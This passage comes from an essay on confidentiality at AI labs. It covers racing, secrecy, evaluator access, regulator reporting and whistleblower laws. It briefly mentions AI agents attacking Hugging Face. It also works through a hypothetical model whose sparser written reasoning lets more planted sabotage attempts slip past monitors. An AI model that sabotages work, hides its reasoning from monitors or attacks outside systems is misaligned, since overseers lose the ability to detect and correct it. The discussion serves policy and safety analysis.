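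Staff also supported a competitor in February 2026, when Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter of solidarity, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and the number later rose to nearly a thousand. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that their employers were negotiating to take over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

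The companies' leaders therefore had a commercial reason to undercut a rival that their own staff wanted to support. Personal hostility may have made this easier. That same month, Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked advertising in chatbots, "clearly dishonest". But Google was reportedly negotiating too, and it had no founding quarrel with Anthropic, so money and political pressure could alone explain the companies' conduct.

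Leaders who dislike each other can also agree in public. After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Altman and Elon Musk both said they supported the idea, months after facing each other in court. Saying so required little of them. A real test of cooperation would be whether Musk let OpenAI's inspectors into xAI, or Altman let Musk's into OpenAI.

Researchers may help overcome their leaders' hostility. Curi reports that any deal between the companies will need the approval of their top scientists. They could also block a deal they distrusted, and could judge it better if their employers let them see what the other side was offering.

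### Should labs lock down their secrets?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, argues in *Situational Awareness* that labs share too much by accident. He describes people discussing technical secrets at parties in San Francisco and says thousands of employees have access to the most important ones. He fears that China will steal the finished models or the methods for training them, and race ahead without the precautions a responsible American lab would take.

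Aschenbrenner thought security would provide time for safety work. A country with a lead of a year or two could slow down when its models became dangerous and still stay ahead, while one with a lead of a month or two could not. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader far ahead of its rivals takes full precautions, which supports this reasoning. Aschenbrenner proposed vetting staff, restricting their freedom to leave, dividing information strictly between them and moving research into secure rooms. He thought private companies could not keep out a determined foreign government without official help.

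In his essay, Aschenbrenner responds to the objection that such measures would slow American research by arguing that progress at 90% of the current speed is worth more than progress a rival can immediately copy. No lab wants to accept the delay alone, so he thinks they should all accept it together.

A better objection is that a lead helps only if someone uses it to slow down. If three American labs are racing one another, a two-year lead over China gives none of them a reason to pause, because each still fears falling behind the other two. Strict compartments could make this worse by hiding each lab's progress from the others and reducing the number of people who can spot a danger. Security therefore needs to come with an agreement between the labs, which requires some openness.

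### Should anyone train advanced AI in secret?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, is more worried about what the public doesn't know. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicted that a lab that built artificial general intelligence would hide it for months while using it to build a stronger system. Only a few dozen people would check whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thought the most likely result was a dangerous system that its makers believed was safe.

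Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because news of a breakthrough would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also doubted that secrecy would keep China from finding out, pointing out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Under his proposal, a lab would keep its model weights secret but publish what its best internal models could do, along with its argument that they were safe. It would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers use those models under monitoring. AI Futures Project estimates that this would put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into examining the safety arguments.

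The weak point is the assumption that rivals are already racing as fast as they can. Altman said that OpenAI paused model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so at least one lab has been willing to slow down briefly. OpenAI might not have paused if it had learned that week that a competitor was about to automate AI research. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this danger is greatest when the race is close and a small lead decides it. Giving ten thousand outside users access to a model would also make it easier for a spy to copy it by collecting its answers.

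Kokotajlo could reply that labs will hear about a rival's breakthrough anyway, because staff talk and move between companies. Employees' accounts of powerful unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 support this. If competitors and foreign spies find out but the public does not, secrecy mainly excludes the people who might demand more caution.

### One project or several?

Merging the labs would remove the need for agreements between them. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Some proposals would go further and put all Western work on artificial general intelligence into a single project, probably with close government involvement.

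Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how combining Western AGI development into a single project would affect racing and security. Western companies would have less reason to race, although teams within the project might still compete. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Combining the West's computer chips could extend its lead, but China might respond by centralizing its own work. The effect on security is also hard to predict, because a single project would have fewer systems to protect but would attract more determined attacks.

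The research group Forethought worries most about concentrated power. A centralized project with no competitor would have little reason to sell its best models to the public, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing. A small group that controlled the project might even be able to seize control of the government. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would do more harm than good, but stresses that it is very uncertain.

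It also argues that competition can improve safety, since labs may examine one another's models or publish safety research to look responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models are a small example. A single project would have no competitor to test its models, and a researcher who lost faith in its leaders would have no rival lab to join.

Forethought's case depends on governments being able to restrain a race between several labs, which it considers fairly feasible. Supporters of a single project can answer that the White House accord, signed almost two years later, put no limit on speed. If governments won't regulate the race, having several labs looks more dangerous than Forethought assumed.

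But merging labs would not necessarily reconcile the people in them. The 2023 proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic would have reunited people who had split partly because they didn't trust one another. In the table above, three fairly friendly teams that know one another's capabilities have a 32% chance of disaster, compared with 42% for two bitter ones. A merger that created new resentments could therefore make the race more dangerous, even with one fewer lab.

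## Which forms of confidentiality do the least damage?

Confidentiality seems to do the least damage when a lab withholds what a thief or competitor could use but shares what people need to judge the risk. For example, a lab can tell its board, a regulator or a rival that a model is dangerous without telling them how to build it.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Who still learns about risks | Evidence for it |
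|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights but sharing safety findings | The trained model | All staff, and usually other labs | Detailed security research; no known split over access to weights |
| Written rules for talking to evaluators | Designs and infrastructure | Evaluators, on agreed subjects | OpenAI's 2026 dismissals suggest that unclear rules do harm |
| Evaluators with access like an employee's | Evidence that rivals could use | Evaluators and the board in full, the public in outline | METR has found problems in Anthropic's risk reports |
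| Confidential reports with a public summary | Trade secrets and security details | Regulators in full, the public in outline | Laws require versions of this, but few results are public |
| Non-disclosure terms that exempt safety concerns | Trade secrets | The board and regulators | OpenAI withdrew harsher terms after a scandal |

Nobody has compared labs that use these arrangements with labs that don't, so the evidence that they prevent splits is indirect.

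### Guard the weights, share the findings

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND described 38 ways to steal a lab's model weights and set out five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable governments. They advised labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to let fewer people access them.

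These measures restrict what people can copy more than what they can know. A safety researcher can test a model through an interface that returns its answers without giving her the file of weights. She and her managers can then argue from the same results, which they can't do if a tent hides the project from her. None of the disputes described so far began because a lab stopped its staff from copying weights.

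Guarding the weights doesn't protect training methods, which a researcher can carry in her head. Amodei and Aschenbrenner worry about those secrets, so labs will probably still want some compartments. Some safety findings are also dangerous to share in full. If a researcher finds a way to make a released model explain how to build a weapon, the lab should fix the flaw before describing the method, but it can tell staff at once that the flaw exists.

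### Rules that people can read in advance

Tomek Korbak said that OpenAI was still writing its policies while it investigated him. A useful rule would list what employees may discuss with an evaluator and name the person who can approve other subjects. It would also set a deadline for an answer, since otherwise a manager could block an inquiry by not replying. Finally, it would protect anyone who followed written advice, even if managers later regretted giving it.

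Contracts need similar limits. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an American law, provides a partial model. It lets people give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law, so a lab would have to extend the exemption to serious safety concerns. It could allow disclosure only to the board, regulators and named evaluators. An exemption that let people tell the press everything would leave the lab's designs unprotected, and few labs would agree to it.

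The lab should also publish its standard terms, because OpenAI's old exit agreements did much of their damage by forbidding people to mention the agreements. A recruit who can read the terms in advance has less reason to feel deceived when she leaves.

### Evaluators with access like an employee's

Some evidence about risk is too sensitive to publish, but the public has good reason not to rely on a company's own summary of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a redacted one. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that carry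 out such assessments, so they could benefit from the proposal.

An outside reviewer can catch errors in a company's risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, with access to unpublished material. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it thought the report's evidence was inadequate. It based its own conclusion partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

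Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had a public and a private version. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a best estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the private one. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

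In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team what it called employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

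According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

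Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, had argued for more openness a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that outsiders can't distinguish a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one unless they see the evidence and methods. She also said that labs learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. If she is right, showing evidence only to evaluators protects commercial secrets but slows the spread of safety methods.

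### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI had not carried out Altman's September commitment by the end of November. The evaluators made clear that the agreements OpenAI announced that month give them much less access than an employee has. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought it might satisfy the White House accord, but concluded it fell short of what Altman had promised.

Transluce gets six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, with a few models, including at least one that the company uses only internally. It can ask for more access, and will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

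Apollo has a team of six and four months for the work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. NPR reported that Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, defended the programme by saying evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its promise, though late.

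Both companies' arrangements are too new to show whether evaluators make staff trust their leaders more. They might, because a worried researcher could raise a concern with someone who has seen the evidence and doesn't depend on her manager. This is less likely at OpenAI, because its rules require that it be told about substantive conversations with employees who aren't on its approved list.

### Confidential reports to regulators

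California's SB 53 already combines confidential reports with public ones. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, though they may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. They send quarterly summaries of internal risks to the state's emergency services office, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

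New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for safety plans. Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for how safe the plan must be, although a company must follow the plan it writes. The European code of practice requires signatories to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

Reports every three months may also come too late. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend a new report whenever a lab starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

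### Whistleblower laws

A regulator may never learn that a report is misleading unless an employee says so. The table compares the laws that could protect that employee.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | In force since January 2026 |
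| New York labour law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | In force; the RAISE Act, which adds no protection of its own, takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer or authorities, and the public in some circumstances | In force |
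| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could allow theft | Federal officials, Congress or a manager | A bill, not yet law |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. A safety researcher is probably covered, but a contractor isn't, nor is an engineer who notices a danger while working on something else. Other California law protects employees more broadly, but mainly when they report something illegal.

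The act still has useful features. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, tell those who use it each month what the company has done in response, and brief officers and directors every quarter. This could help staff whose complaints to a manager have had no effect. If an employee proves that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

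The burden of proof can decide a retaliation case. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

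EU law protects the widest range of people and lets them go public if, for example, authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But it would probably do little for researchers in San Francisco or at DeepMind in London, which is outside the EU.

The public can't yet tell how often AI staff use these laws. California's attorney general must start publishing anonymized annual summaries of reports in 2027, and the EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. None of the disputes described so far is known to have tested the new protections in court. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. Congress had not passed it as of August 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current term ends in early January.

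### An example: a model that is harder to monitor

Suppose a lab tests a new model design by planting 100 sabotage attempts. Its monitors catch 90 with the old design and 60 with the new one, because the new model writes down less of its reasoning. The new design also makes training 30% cheaper. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI faced similar questions over Astra.

The team that built the model needs access to all the information about it, including the design and the records of the 40 missed attempts. Any member could take the design to a rival, but the lab can't fix the problem without the team.

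Other staff who use the model need to know that monitors miss 40% of the planted attempts and which tasks they shouldn't give it unsupervised, but they don't need to know the design. After learning this, someone may tell the press that the lab can't control its model. But if the lab says nothing, an engineer might give the model access to important systems, then stop trusting her managers when she learns that they knew the risk.

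The board needs the catch rates, the expected savings, the managers' plan and any objections from the team. It should hear some of this directly from the researchers, since OpenAI's directors in 2023 had come to doubt what their chief executive told them. Telling a handful of directors adds little risk of a leak, although a director with ties to another AI company might have to leave the room.

An outside evaluator needs to test both models, read the missed attempts and learn enough about the design to judge whether better monitors would help. This is the riskiest disclosure outside the company because it includes part of the design and evaluators may work with several labs. METR, for instance, has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The lab can reduce the risk by keeping the material on its own computers and showing the design to only one or two evaluators.

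A regulator needs the catch rates, a description of how the lab uses the model, its safeguards and the evaluator's conclusions, but not the design. A hacker or a careless official could still expose the weakness, and someone might exploit it before the lab fixes it. If managers don't report the problem, a safety researcher in California may not be sure that SB 53 protects her if she does, because weak monitoring isn't necessarily a "specific and substantial danger". But if the lab's published plan promised effective monitoring, she could report that the company had broken its plan.

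Rival labs need to know that designs of this kind can weaken monitoring, and how to test for it. From this warning alone, they can infer that the idea works well enough to be worth testing, and if they also learn about the 30% saving, they may rush to copy it. The lab could instead publish its test without describing the design and propose a common minimum, such as catching at least 80 out of 100 planted attempts. An evaluator could confirm that each lab's models pass without revealing how any of them work, and keep some of the attempts secret so that labs can't train their models to pass.

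This would be a way to check the kind of commitment Mikita Balesni was seeking. It works only if evaluators can publish a result about an unreleased model, and Transluce's current agreement forbids that.

### Is every new reader a possible leak?

Security staff can object that each of these disclosures gives a secret to more people, any of whom might sell it, mention it by accident or lose it to a hacker. Evaluators are also small organizations that may be easier to attack than a large company. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but called both near-misses.

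A new reader adds less risk of a leak when many people already know the secret. Suppose each person has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. If 1,000 employees know it, the chance of at least one leak is 63.2%, and adding six evaluators raises this to 63.5%. If only 20 people know it, the chance is 2.0%, and six evaluators raise it to 2.6%. The objection is therefore much stronger for a closely held design than for test results that half the company has seen.

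Companies also share secrets with outsiders when they have good reason to. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers routinely receive them. A foreign government probably has more reason to spy on an AI evaluator than on an accountant, so the comparison supports sharing only under strict controls.

The calculation also assumes that new readers don't change how everyone else behaves. If employees were less likely to go to the press because they could talk to a trusted evaluator, and each person's chance of leaking fell from 0.1% to 0.09%, the total risk with 1,006 readers would fall to 59.6%. Nobody has measured whether evaluators have this effect. It would be more likely at a lab where employees can speak to evaluators without asking permission.
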